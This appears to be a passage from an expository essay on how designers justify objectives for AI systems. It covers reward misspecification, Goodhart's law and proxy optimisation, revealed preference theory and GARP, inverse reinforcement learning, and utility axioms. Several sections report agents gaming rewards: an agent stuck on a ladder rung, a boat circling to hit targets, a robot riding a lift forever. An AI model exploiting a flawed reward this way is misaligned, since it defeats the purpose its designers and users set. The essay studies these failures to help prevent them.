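The closest test is of a related method, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had language models propose the outcomes, then fitted weights to preferences between imagined results. They tried this on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for diabetes patients and driving on a highway. Each task had a "true" reward function, and they measured how closely the learned function's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true function's. The learned functions matched it better than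 reward functions that a language model wrote directly. Even giving the model a very detailed description of the true reward often did not improve the function it wrote.

These results support learning weights from comparisons. But the preferences came from the true reward function or a language model, never from a person, so the tests provide little evidence of how well people would answer. They also can't show whether asking why leads designers to the right purposes, because the researchers fixed each task's purpose in advance.

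### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Each minute it waits at the depot, there is a 1 in 18 chance that the lift comes. It then spends a minute in the lift, where it loses 1 point for electricity, and a minute delivering the parcel, which earns 21 points. After that it is back at the depot. A round takes 20 minutes on average and earns 20 points, or 1 point a minute. The robot could also stay in the lift and lose a point every minute, which is the worst it can do.

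The designer notices that the robot can't deliver anything without taking the lift. To encourage the robot to take it, she replaces the electricity cost with a reward of 2 points for each minute in the lift. A round now earns 23 points in 20 minutes, or 1.15 a minute, but staying in the lift earns 2 a minute. A robot that maximises the new reward gets into the lift and never delivers another parcel. Any reward above about 1.1 points a minute has the same effect, even though a delivery earns 21.

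This example adds numbers to a three-state problem from Marklund and colleagues. They explain the error by separating a state's reward, which is what the agent earns there, from its value, which also counts what the agent can expect to earn later, compared with its average. The lift has a reward of −1, but a robot in the lift earns 20 points in the next two minutes instead of the usual 2, so being there is worth 18 points more than being at the depot. The designer gave the lift a positive reward because it had a high value.

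Marklund and colleagues say that an objective conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale, it equals (1 − β) times the reward plus β times the value, with β above 0. With the numbers above, the robot stays in the lift if β is more than about 0.11. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above 0 leads to the worst possible result if the delivery is valuable enough and the lift comes rarely enough.

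Learning the reward from people's choices can cause the same error. Someone who understands the robot's job will prefer a step into the lift to another minute at the depot. A common learning method assumes that people choose by comparing the rewards earned so far, so it assigns a higher reward to being in the lift. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value of each state as its reward if people take later rewards into account, the data consist of enough comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, and these comparisons link all the states. The robot would then earn 18 points a minute more in the lift than at the depot.

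Similar errors have occurred in games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned its reward from human comparisons climbed to the top rung and stayed there, which Van Roy attributes to the confusion of reward with value. In a boat race whose designers rewarded hitting targets along the course, an agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. Marklund and colleagues think the error is severe when an agent can rarely reach the end but can repeat the means without limit, as in both of these games. Their theorem covers only the three-state problem, though, and we can't infer from a few games how common the error is elsewhere.

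Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a simpler case, in which an agent has to cross a grid to a goal as quickly as possible. If it loses a point at each step, the fastest route gets the highest total. If it instead gains a point for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect points forever by stepping back and forth. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. In a review of 19 papers on self-driving cars, however, Knox and his co-authors found that 13 added rewards for helpful behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

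The advice has a drawback, because a reward for a useful step can make learning much faster, as the penalty for thirst probably did for the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to give such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for reaching a useful state and loses it on leaving. If the robot gains 2 points on entering the lift and loses them on getting out, it again earns 20 points for a full round, and it loses a point for each minute it stays in the lift.

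### Why a good proxy can stop working

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Marilyn Strathern generalised this into the familiar form of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

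*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The purpose is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars imitate human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. When they learn to maximise average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than when the cars imitate human drivers.

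The correlation was real, but it came from ordinary driving, and an optimiser may find behaviour that no ordinary driver would try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target. This does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful.

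Whether it helps to select harder on a proxy depends partly on how the proxy's errors compare with the quantity it stands for. Suppose an employer hires the people with the highest exam scores. If scores depend mostly on ability, the top 1% are very able. If one candidate in 50 has seen the questions beforehand, the top 1% may all be people who saw them, and being more selective no longer helps. Maier and colleagues describe three outcomes of selecting ever more extreme proxy scores. Harder selection keeps helping if extreme amounts of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it stops helping and eventually does harm.

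A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

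Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce, but later increases do more harm than good. A designer who checked the results halfway through would see no problem with the proxy.

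Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about proxies like this one. They assume that utility rises with every attribute, and that raising any attribute uses up limited resources. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

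An attribute's minimum may not be very bad, so the main theorem needs a further condition. For any level of utility u, every attribute must have fixed limits, and any state outside those limits must be either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Since u can be any number, the harm has no limit. If the condition fails, some proxy and some way of optimising it avoid this result.

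In the recommendation example, utility can't fall below 14.1 at the proxy's maximum, because the squares make negative diversity use up resources instead of freeing them. The harm is unlimited in a different example, where two attributes x and y add up to at most zero and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further unit lost of either attribute lowers utility by more than the last. If the proxy is x alone, the machine raises x and lowers y by the same amount. Utility is −2 when x is 0, about −7.5 when x is 2, and about −148 when x is 5.

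The result depends heavily on the assumption about resources, which makes all the attributes compete. In practice, an omitted attribute may improve along with the proxy, as when shorter commutes also reduce pollution. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the machine can keep the omitted attributes constant, although they admit that this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Changing the proxy regularly can also help. If the machine wastes no resources and the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, small enough steps are sure to raise utility. A designer can therefore justify using a proxy until the next change without claiming that it will work forever.

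Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by measuring the information a designer must supply. They prove that keeping a very capable agent safe while it maximises a fixed proxy may require an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that you can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is, which is far from true of ordinary preferences. They extend the proof to groups of equally good outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of one another. They also prove that even with very little information, some proxy does better than acting on no information, provided the agent optimises it only mildly.

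The causal claim behind a proxy has to hold for the amount of optimisation the designer intends to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends testing a proxy under the pressures and interventions it will guide. For the self-driving cars, this means training a few to maximise average speed and then timing everyone's commute. Records of a million ordinary journeys could not replace that test, because nobody on those journeys was trying to maximise average speed.

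## Justifying an objective by the choices people make

People also defend an objective by pointing to what others choose. A supermarket that stocks its shelves to maximise sales might say that its customers have shown what they want, so it needn't ask about their purposes. Economists call the ranking they infer from such choices revealed preference. The supermarket's defence assumes that the choices fit a single objective and that this objective is worth pursuing. Economists have an exact test of whether choices fit an objective, but people can pass it and still regret what they chose, and choices that pass usually fit many objectives.

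### From Samuelson to Afriat

Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938. As Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), economists widely thought that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to do without it. He started from a condition on choices, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, states it for choices from any set of options: if someone picks x when y is available, they never pick only y from a set that contains both.

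The weak axiom compares two options at a time. According to Hammond's *Rationality in Economics*, Samuelson overlooked difficulties with three or more goods, where choices can form a longer cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker dealt with these in 1950 by ruling out cycles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, although Samuelson's programme had set out to remove utility from economics.

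The usual test today is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it with two relations. If a consumer buys the bundle x at prices p, the bundle costs p·x.

- x R y means that p·x ≥ p·y. The consumer could have bought y for the same money or less, so x is revealed to be at least as good.
- x P y means that p·x > p·y. The consumer could have bought y and had money left over, so x is revealed to be strictly better.

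In words, GARP forbids a chain of purchases in which each is revealed at least as good as the next, and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. In symbols, there must be no purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₖ such that

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁.

By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, concave (roughly, extra units add no more than earlier ones) and strictly increasing (more of any good is always better). Without a condition like the last one, the test would rule nothing out, because a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases.

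It is easy to see why an optimiser satisfies GARP. A forbidden chain would require U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … ≥ U(xₖ) > U(x₁), so x₁ would have to score higher than itself. The surprising part is the converse. If there is no forbidden chain, Afriat showed that one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the purchases. Finding uₜ and λₜ is a linear programming problem, so a computer can do it quickly.

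### A buyer who violates the axiom

Suppose a buyer purchases tea and coffee. When tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, she buys two packets of tea and one of coffee, or (2, 1). When the prices are the other way round, she buys (1, 2). The costs are:

| Prices | Cost of (2, 1) | Cost of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 2, coffee 1 | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tea 1, coffee 2 | 4 | 5 (bought) |

Each time, she spent 5 when the other bundle cost only 4, so (2, 1) is revealed strictly better than (1, 2) and vice versa. No utility function that rises with both goods can fit these purchases.

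If she had bought (1, 2) at the first prices and (2, 1) at the second, each purchase would have cost 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5. If 4 was all she spent each time, her purchases don't show how the two bundles compare, and they satisfy GARP. If a and b are the numbers of packets of tea and coffee, her purchases maximise a × b, because she spends half her money on each good. They also maximise the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, a function that Afriat's method can produce. The two functions rank some other bundles differently. The product is higher for two packets of each than for eight packets of coffee alone (4 against 0), while Afriat's function is higher for the eight packets of coffee (8 against 6). A shop choosing between these two bundles as a gift for her could use her purchases to justify either.

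GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists often use Afriat's efficiency index to measure how badly someone fails. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as showing a preference only over bundles that cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e for which no forbidden chain remains. In the example, the buyer spent 5 and the other bundle cost 4. If e is above 0.8, then 5e is more than 4 and the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the two amounts are equal, so neither bundle is shown to be strictly better and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8.

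The index estimates waste. At the first prices, she paid 5 for a bundle when she could have paid 4 for one that her other purchase shows she prefers, so she could have saved 20% of her budget. The index doesn't mean that 80% of her choices were rational.

A perfect index does not quite guarantee that GARP holds. In *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) give an example in which someone buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. The bundle (2, 5) would have cost 9 at the first prices, and (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12 at the second prices, so there is a forbidden chain. But any e below 1 breaks the chain, so the index is 1. A tiny change to the first bundle would also remove the violation. Chen and colleagues prove that no measure of this kind can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only to data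 that satisfy GARP.

### Testing people and language models

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index to measure how well people make decisions. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices each over the internet. In each choice, a participant divided points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and each account was equally likely to be the one. The exchange rate between the accounts and the size of the budget varied at random. At the end, the computer picked one choice and paid €0.25 for each point won.

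The average index was 0.881, so participants could be said to have wasted about 12% of their budget on average. Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. In households where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, wealth was 15–19% greater, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that consistency reflects an ability that also matters outside the experiment. Adding further controls barely changed the association, which supports their reading, though controls cannot show that consistency caused the greater wealth.

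The same experiment shows how someone can be consistent and still choose badly. Suppose putting everything in the blue account gives an even chance of 60 points, and putting everything in the red account gives an even chance of 100. Someone who always puts everything in blue gets a perfect index, because their choices maximise the number of blue points. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in the same account. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733. This stricter test assumes that the colour of an account shouldn't matter, which is a sensible assumption about what to want but goes beyond consistency.

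Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, because a longer test gives people more chances to contradict themselves. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 154 people made 50 choices among three goods. Their average index was 0.870, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP exactly. The paper also cites Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found the index highly sensitive to the test's design.

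Language models have done better than people on tests like these. In 2023 Yiting Chen and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the average index was above 0.997 in every domain. However, each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model could also get a perfect score by always spending half its budget on each good, since this maximises a × b, the product of the two quantities. The score would then reflect a simple rule of arithmetic and would not show that the model wanted anything.

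Newer tests show the same mixture of consistency and fragility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, from March 2026, concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of decision. For example, Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. In July 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported results from several models, using the numerical scores that a model gives to each option before it answers. All of the models preferred more to less, and their preferences were highly transitive. The paper treats this consistency as separate from whether models ignore economically irrelevant features of a question. The models also differed enough to imply different rankings of the same risky portfolios, so a client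 can't tell from a model's consistency which portfolio it will choose.

Andrews proposes penalising inconsistency when training models, which is attractive because nobody has to label the right answers. But he points out that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible beliefs and goals. Even if the penalty makes a model's choices fit some objective, the developer needs other evidence that the objective is good.

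### Must a rational person optimise?

Unlike purchases, many choices don't involve prices or budgets. Amartya Sen stated two conditions for choices from menus of any kind. Let S and S′ be menus, where S′ contains everything in S and perhaps more, and let h(S) be the set of options someone is willing to choose from S.

- Condition alpha: if x is on the menu S and belongs to h(S′), then x belongs to h(S).
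- Condition beta: if x belongs to both h(S) and h(S′), and y belongs to h(S), then y belongs to h(S′).

Sen illustrated alpha and beta with sport. Alpha implies that a world champion from Pakistan is also a champion of Pakistan. Beta implies that if one champion of Pakistan is a world champion, all the joint champions of Pakistan are world champions too. Someone who can choose from every possible menu satisfies both conditions if and only if they always choose the best options according to some complete and transitive ranking. The conditions look mild, so they seem to show that any rational person must be an optimiser.

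Mongin denies this, mainly because he finds beta much less compelling than alpha. Suppose someone choosing which job to apply for compares jobs a, b and c two at a time and is willing to take either job in each pair. When she considers all three together, she settles on a. This violates beta, but Mongin sees nothing irrational in it, because her comparisons in pairs were only preliminary. He suspects that beta seems attractive because of the sporting example, where it would be unfair to strip only one of two joint champions of the title. Rejecting a job is not unfair to the job.

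Satisfying beta also takes more effort. Someone who compares jobs in pairs and keeps either one when they tie needs to remember only one job at a time. To satisfy beta, she would have to remember every job that tied and make more comparisons. As with the firm that paid its programmers, the ranking leaves out the work of finding the best option.

In practice nobody chooses from every menu, so an analyst has an incomplete record and needs a stronger condition that uses chains of choices, such as GARP. Mongin also objects to linking choices in this way. Suppose a job candidate is willing to take either a prestigious post with low pay or a middling post. She is also willing to take either the middling post or a junior one with high pay, but she has never managed to compare the prestigious post with the junior one. The analyst links her choices and concludes that she is willing to take either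 the prestigious post or the junior one. Mongin replies that she is in some sense committed by the choices she made, but not by what an observer infers from them. If she later chooses the junior post over the prestigious one, she may simply have made up her mind.

Mongin's argument shows that the theorems describe what an optimiser's choices look like, and that someone can reasonably choose in other ways.

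### Menus, duties and beliefs

Sen later argued that even alpha can fail for good reasons. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he described a guest who is offered a bowl with one apple in it and takes nothing, because she doesn't want to take the last one. She would have taken that same apple if the bowl had held two, which violates alpha. If she is equally happy with either apple, she can still satisfy beta. She seems to be the kind of person Mongin wrote that he could not think of, someone who violates alpha and satisfies beta without being inconsistent.

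A menu can also change what someone believes. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If he had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have gone home, because you would have learned something about him from the offer.

An economist can defend alpha by describing the options in more detail, so that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another behind. Hausman points out that any choices would pass the test if we could redescribe the options freely. Suppose Jack chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The cycle disappears if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options. So we have to decide which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting only the differences that make it rational to have a preference. Leaving a host without fruit is plausibly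 such a difference, and the colour of an account is not. But we can't learn which differences count just by watching what people choose, so the consistency test depends on a judgement about reasons.

Sen's essay *Rational Fools* (1977) pointed out that people sometimes choose an option out of duty or commitment, even though they expect to be worse off. In Hausman's example, Bonnie would enjoy going out with her friends but stays home because she promised to babysit. A program that books her evenings and treats her choices as a guide to what she enjoys would offer her more babysitting.

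A more basic difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although she is alive and he could have eloped with her. If preference is just choice, he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. Hausman concludes that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the person believed.

For Hausman, then, preferences are judgements. To prefer x to y is to rank x above y, taking into account everything one considers relevant. This ranking combines with beliefs to cause a choice. On this view, people can have preferences about things they can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy can't choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but we can't explain why he proposes without knowing that he wants her to accept. Because preferences are judgements, they are also open to criticism. Someone who prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee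 may change her mind when she reads that the strawberry has caused an outbreak of *E. coli*.

Hausman's account does not fully answer Sen's worry about duty. It includes duties among the things people consider relevant, so Bonnie does prefer to stay home, given her promise. If the booking program is supposed to make her evenings enjoyable, it still has to separate what she likes from what she thinks she ought to do.

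Some economists and philosophers still identify preference with choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that utility maximisation and choice are "synonymous" in standard economics. On their view a utility function summarises behaviour, so discoveries about the brain can't refute it. This position is reasonable for someone who wants to predict purchases, but less useful to the supermarket. If "customers maximise f" just means that f summarises what they buy, it gives the supermarket no further reason to maximise f. The supermarket could add that people are entitled to run their own lives, and that shops should therefore give them what they choose. That is a serious reason, but it is a moral principle, which sales figures can't establish.

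Johanna Thoma has defended revealed preference theory against the argument from belief. In her example, which Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Thoma proposes describing the options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam counts as having chosen avocado. Hausman replies that an observer would then need to know Sam's beliefs to know what he had chosen, whereas the theory was supposed to need only observable behaviour. Thoma also argues that ignoring what goes on inside the chooser lets economists apply the same theory whatever process produces the choices. Beck answers that they can do this without identifying preference with choice. Preferences can be mental states defined by what they do, such as causing choices in combination with beliefs, without any claim about how the brain carries this out. His reply removes much of the motivation for Thoma's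 view, though it doesn't prove her wrong.

### Clicks and considered wishes

A company that optimises for clicks or viewing time assumes that people want what they choose to watch. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examined this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which keeps watching whenever the next item is tempting, and a reflective side, which considers whether the item is worth the time. The company wants to make its users better off, not to profit at their expense, but it can see only how long they stay and not which side made the decision.

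A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Each video takes a minute, which the user could otherwise spend on something worth 1 point to her. The first video is worth 5 points and later ones are worth nothing, so she wants to watch one and stop. But after each video, there is a 50% chance that she watches another on impulse. On average, she watches two videos and ends up 5 − 2 = 3 points better off than if she had stayed away.

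The company now tests two changes. One makes the videos more tempting, so that the chance of watching another rises to 80%. The other leaves the temptation alone but finds her three more videos worth 5 points each:

| | Average videos watched | Value of videos | Value of time spent | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| More tempting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| More worth watching | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

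Both changes raise viewing from two videos to five, so a company that maximises viewing time has no reason to prefer one over the other, even though one eliminates the benefit to the user and the other multiplies it by five. If the company made the videos even more tempting, a user who could foresee the result would have a reason to delete the app.

The original model is theoretical, so it can't be used to estimate how much of anyone's viewing is impulsive, but it does show that the company's good intentions are not enough. A consistency test wouldn't reveal the problem either. A user who always watched the most tempting video would pass perfectly, and the objective that fitted her choices would rank videos by how tempting they are.

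### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to learn objectives from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions would make an agent's behaviour optimal. There are always many. For example, if every state has a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured small rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives a definite answer, but it doesn't show that the agent has those rewards.

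If a traveller who minimises a weighted score always takes route B over route A, the weight w that she gives to the worst case must be at least 1/4. If a new route opens with an average of 44 minutes and a worst case of 70, its score is 44 + 26w, while B's is 50 + 10w, so the new route is better only if w is less than 0.375. Weights of 0.3 and 0.9 both fit every journey she has made, but a program that infers 0.3 would send her down the new route, and one that infers 0.9 would keep her on B.

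Watching her choose among more routes would narrow the range of w, if she really does minimise such a score. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the problem is much worse if she might make mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they explain behaviour by a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. Her habit of taking route B then has at least three explanations:

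- She wants a reliable journey and plans well.
- She wants an unreliable journey and always does the opposite of what would get her one.
- She wants nothing in particular and takes route B automatically.

Each explanation can be extended to predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't show which is right. Choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations, such as the last two, are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A program that reproduces someone's behaviour needs only a short addition to become an explanation in which the person wants nothing and just acts that way. They also argue, less conclusively, that the true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include which actions were mistakes. So an observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

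In ordinary life we easily make such assumptions, for example that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want, and that someone who swears after missing a train wanted to catch it. We can therefore still hope to learn what people want, but the result undermines the claim that behaviour alone justifies an objective.

Later research has established how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function under those assumptions. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) showed that an observer who can put a rational agent in new environments needs relatively few experiments to learn its reward function as fully as behaviour allows. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021) studied agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, in a known random pattern. They showed that an observer who sees such an agent pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently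 different environments can recover its reward function up to an added constant.

Alice may have chosen vegetables over ice cream for the taste or for her health, and a change of environment can help us tell which. If she starts taking a supplement that gives her the same health benefits and then switches to ice cream, she was probably eating vegetables for her health. This inference still assumes that she believes the supplement works.

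Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues compared what different kinds of data leave undecided about a reward function with what different uses of it require. For example, a bonus like the one the robot gained on entering the lift and lost on leaving doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so a designer who wants only the best behaviour doesn't need to know whether the reward includes it. Other differences between reward functions have no effect in the environment where the data came from but matter in a new one, as the traveller's weight did when the new route opened.

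The video company could try to get better data by asking users the next day which videos had been worth their time. If users said that the last three were a waste, the company would have a reason to stop recommending videos like those. But it would be assuming that these answers are a better guide to what users want than their clicks the night before. That assumption is often good, but the company would have to defend it by argument, because the clicks and the answers are both just things that users did.

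## Justifying an objective by axioms of rational preference

Some defences of an objective start from conditions that any sensible set of preferences should satisfy. The defender then cites a proof that preferences satisfying these conditions always amount to maximising some function. Mathematicians call such a result a representation theorem, and the best known is the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If the conditions are right, an objective can't be faulted for reducing everything to one number.

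### Four axioms about lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, or axioms, concern lotteries. A lottery yields one of several outcomes, each with a known probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and chocolate. Suppose Mia prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate.

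1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, Mia prefers one of them or is indifferent. She may like an apple and a pear equally, but she must be able to compare them.
2. Transitivity. If she likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. So she must like an apple at least as much as chocolate.
3. Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them. Because she prefers an apple to a banana, she prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, however biased the coin is.
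4. Continuity. If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. So there is some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, that Mia likes exactly as much as a banana for certain.

The theorem states that Mia's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

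*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build the function. We give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If Mia's break-even point for the banana is a 70% chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.7. We can then work out preferences we never asked her about. An even chance of a banana or chocolate has an expected utility of 0.35, and a 40% chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, has 0.4, so she must prefer the chance of an apple.

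We could also have given the apple 30 and the chocolate 10, which would put the banana at 24 and leave every ranking the same. The axioms determine the function except for its scale and origin, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of 24 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of differences are meaningful. On both scales, the step from chocolate to banana is 7/3 times the step from banana to apple.

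Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed on chocolate, Mia's choice makes no difference. If it landed the other way, she wants the apple. So she should choose the coin that offers an apple.

Many people nevertheless break the independence axiom. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices like these. Offered either £1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered either an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, many of the same people take the chance of £5 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of £1 million in both options. Independence therefore requires people to take the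 option with a chance of £5 million both times or neither time.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take Allais's example to show that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. This is too broad, because someone can satisfy every axiom and still turn down a gamble that pays more on average. If their utility for money is its square root, £49 for certain has a utility of 7, while an even chance of £100 or nothing has an expected utility of only 5, even though it pays £50 on average. Independence does rule out giving extra weight to certainty itself, as Allais's choosers seem to do.

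### From utilities to rewards

The reward hypothesis, that maximising a total of rewards can express every goal, needs a further axiom. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each made up of an observation and an action by the agent. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and a designer could reward each step by the amount it adds. But that amount may depend on the whole history up to that step, and designers usually want a reward that depends only on the latest step.

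The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, makes this possible. Let t·A mean that step t happens first and the lottery A follows. For each step t there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between these mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

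In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ × (u(A) − u(B)).

So putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference in their values, but can't reverse it. Suppose a robot will deliver a parcel worth either 21 points or 11, and the step t is a one-minute wait. If γ is 0.9, the wait reduces the difference from 10 points to 9. If γ is 1, the difference stays at 10, and the designer doesn't mind which delivery the wait delays.

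Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ, each depending only on the step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and following history h, where a history with no steps has a utility of zero. The expected utility must also match the preferences, as before.

The car passenger's objective, a weighted sum of minutes, dollars and hard brakings, fits this formula. The reward for each step is the negative of that step's weighted sum, and γ is always 1. If minutes and dollars each have a weight of 1, a 30-minute trip with a $5 toll and no hard braking scores −35, no matter where on the route the toll is.

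As an example of a goal that doesn't fit, suppose a car's owner wants only that it keep to the same side along two stretches of an empty private road. For staying on the left to beat switching from left to right, the second stretch must give a higher reward for driving on the left. For staying on the right to beat switching from right to left, it must give a higher reward for driving on the right. No reward that depends only on the current side can do both, and discounting doesn't help because it can't reverse a preference. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar example to a violation of the fifth axiom. The owner can avoid the problem by having the car observe, on the second stretch, which side it used on the first.

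One of the paper's background assumptions is that two ways of behaving must rank equally if they lead to the same histories. This also excludes some goals. If nobody ever offers a guard a bribe, for example, no reward can favour a guard who would refuse one over a guard who would accept.

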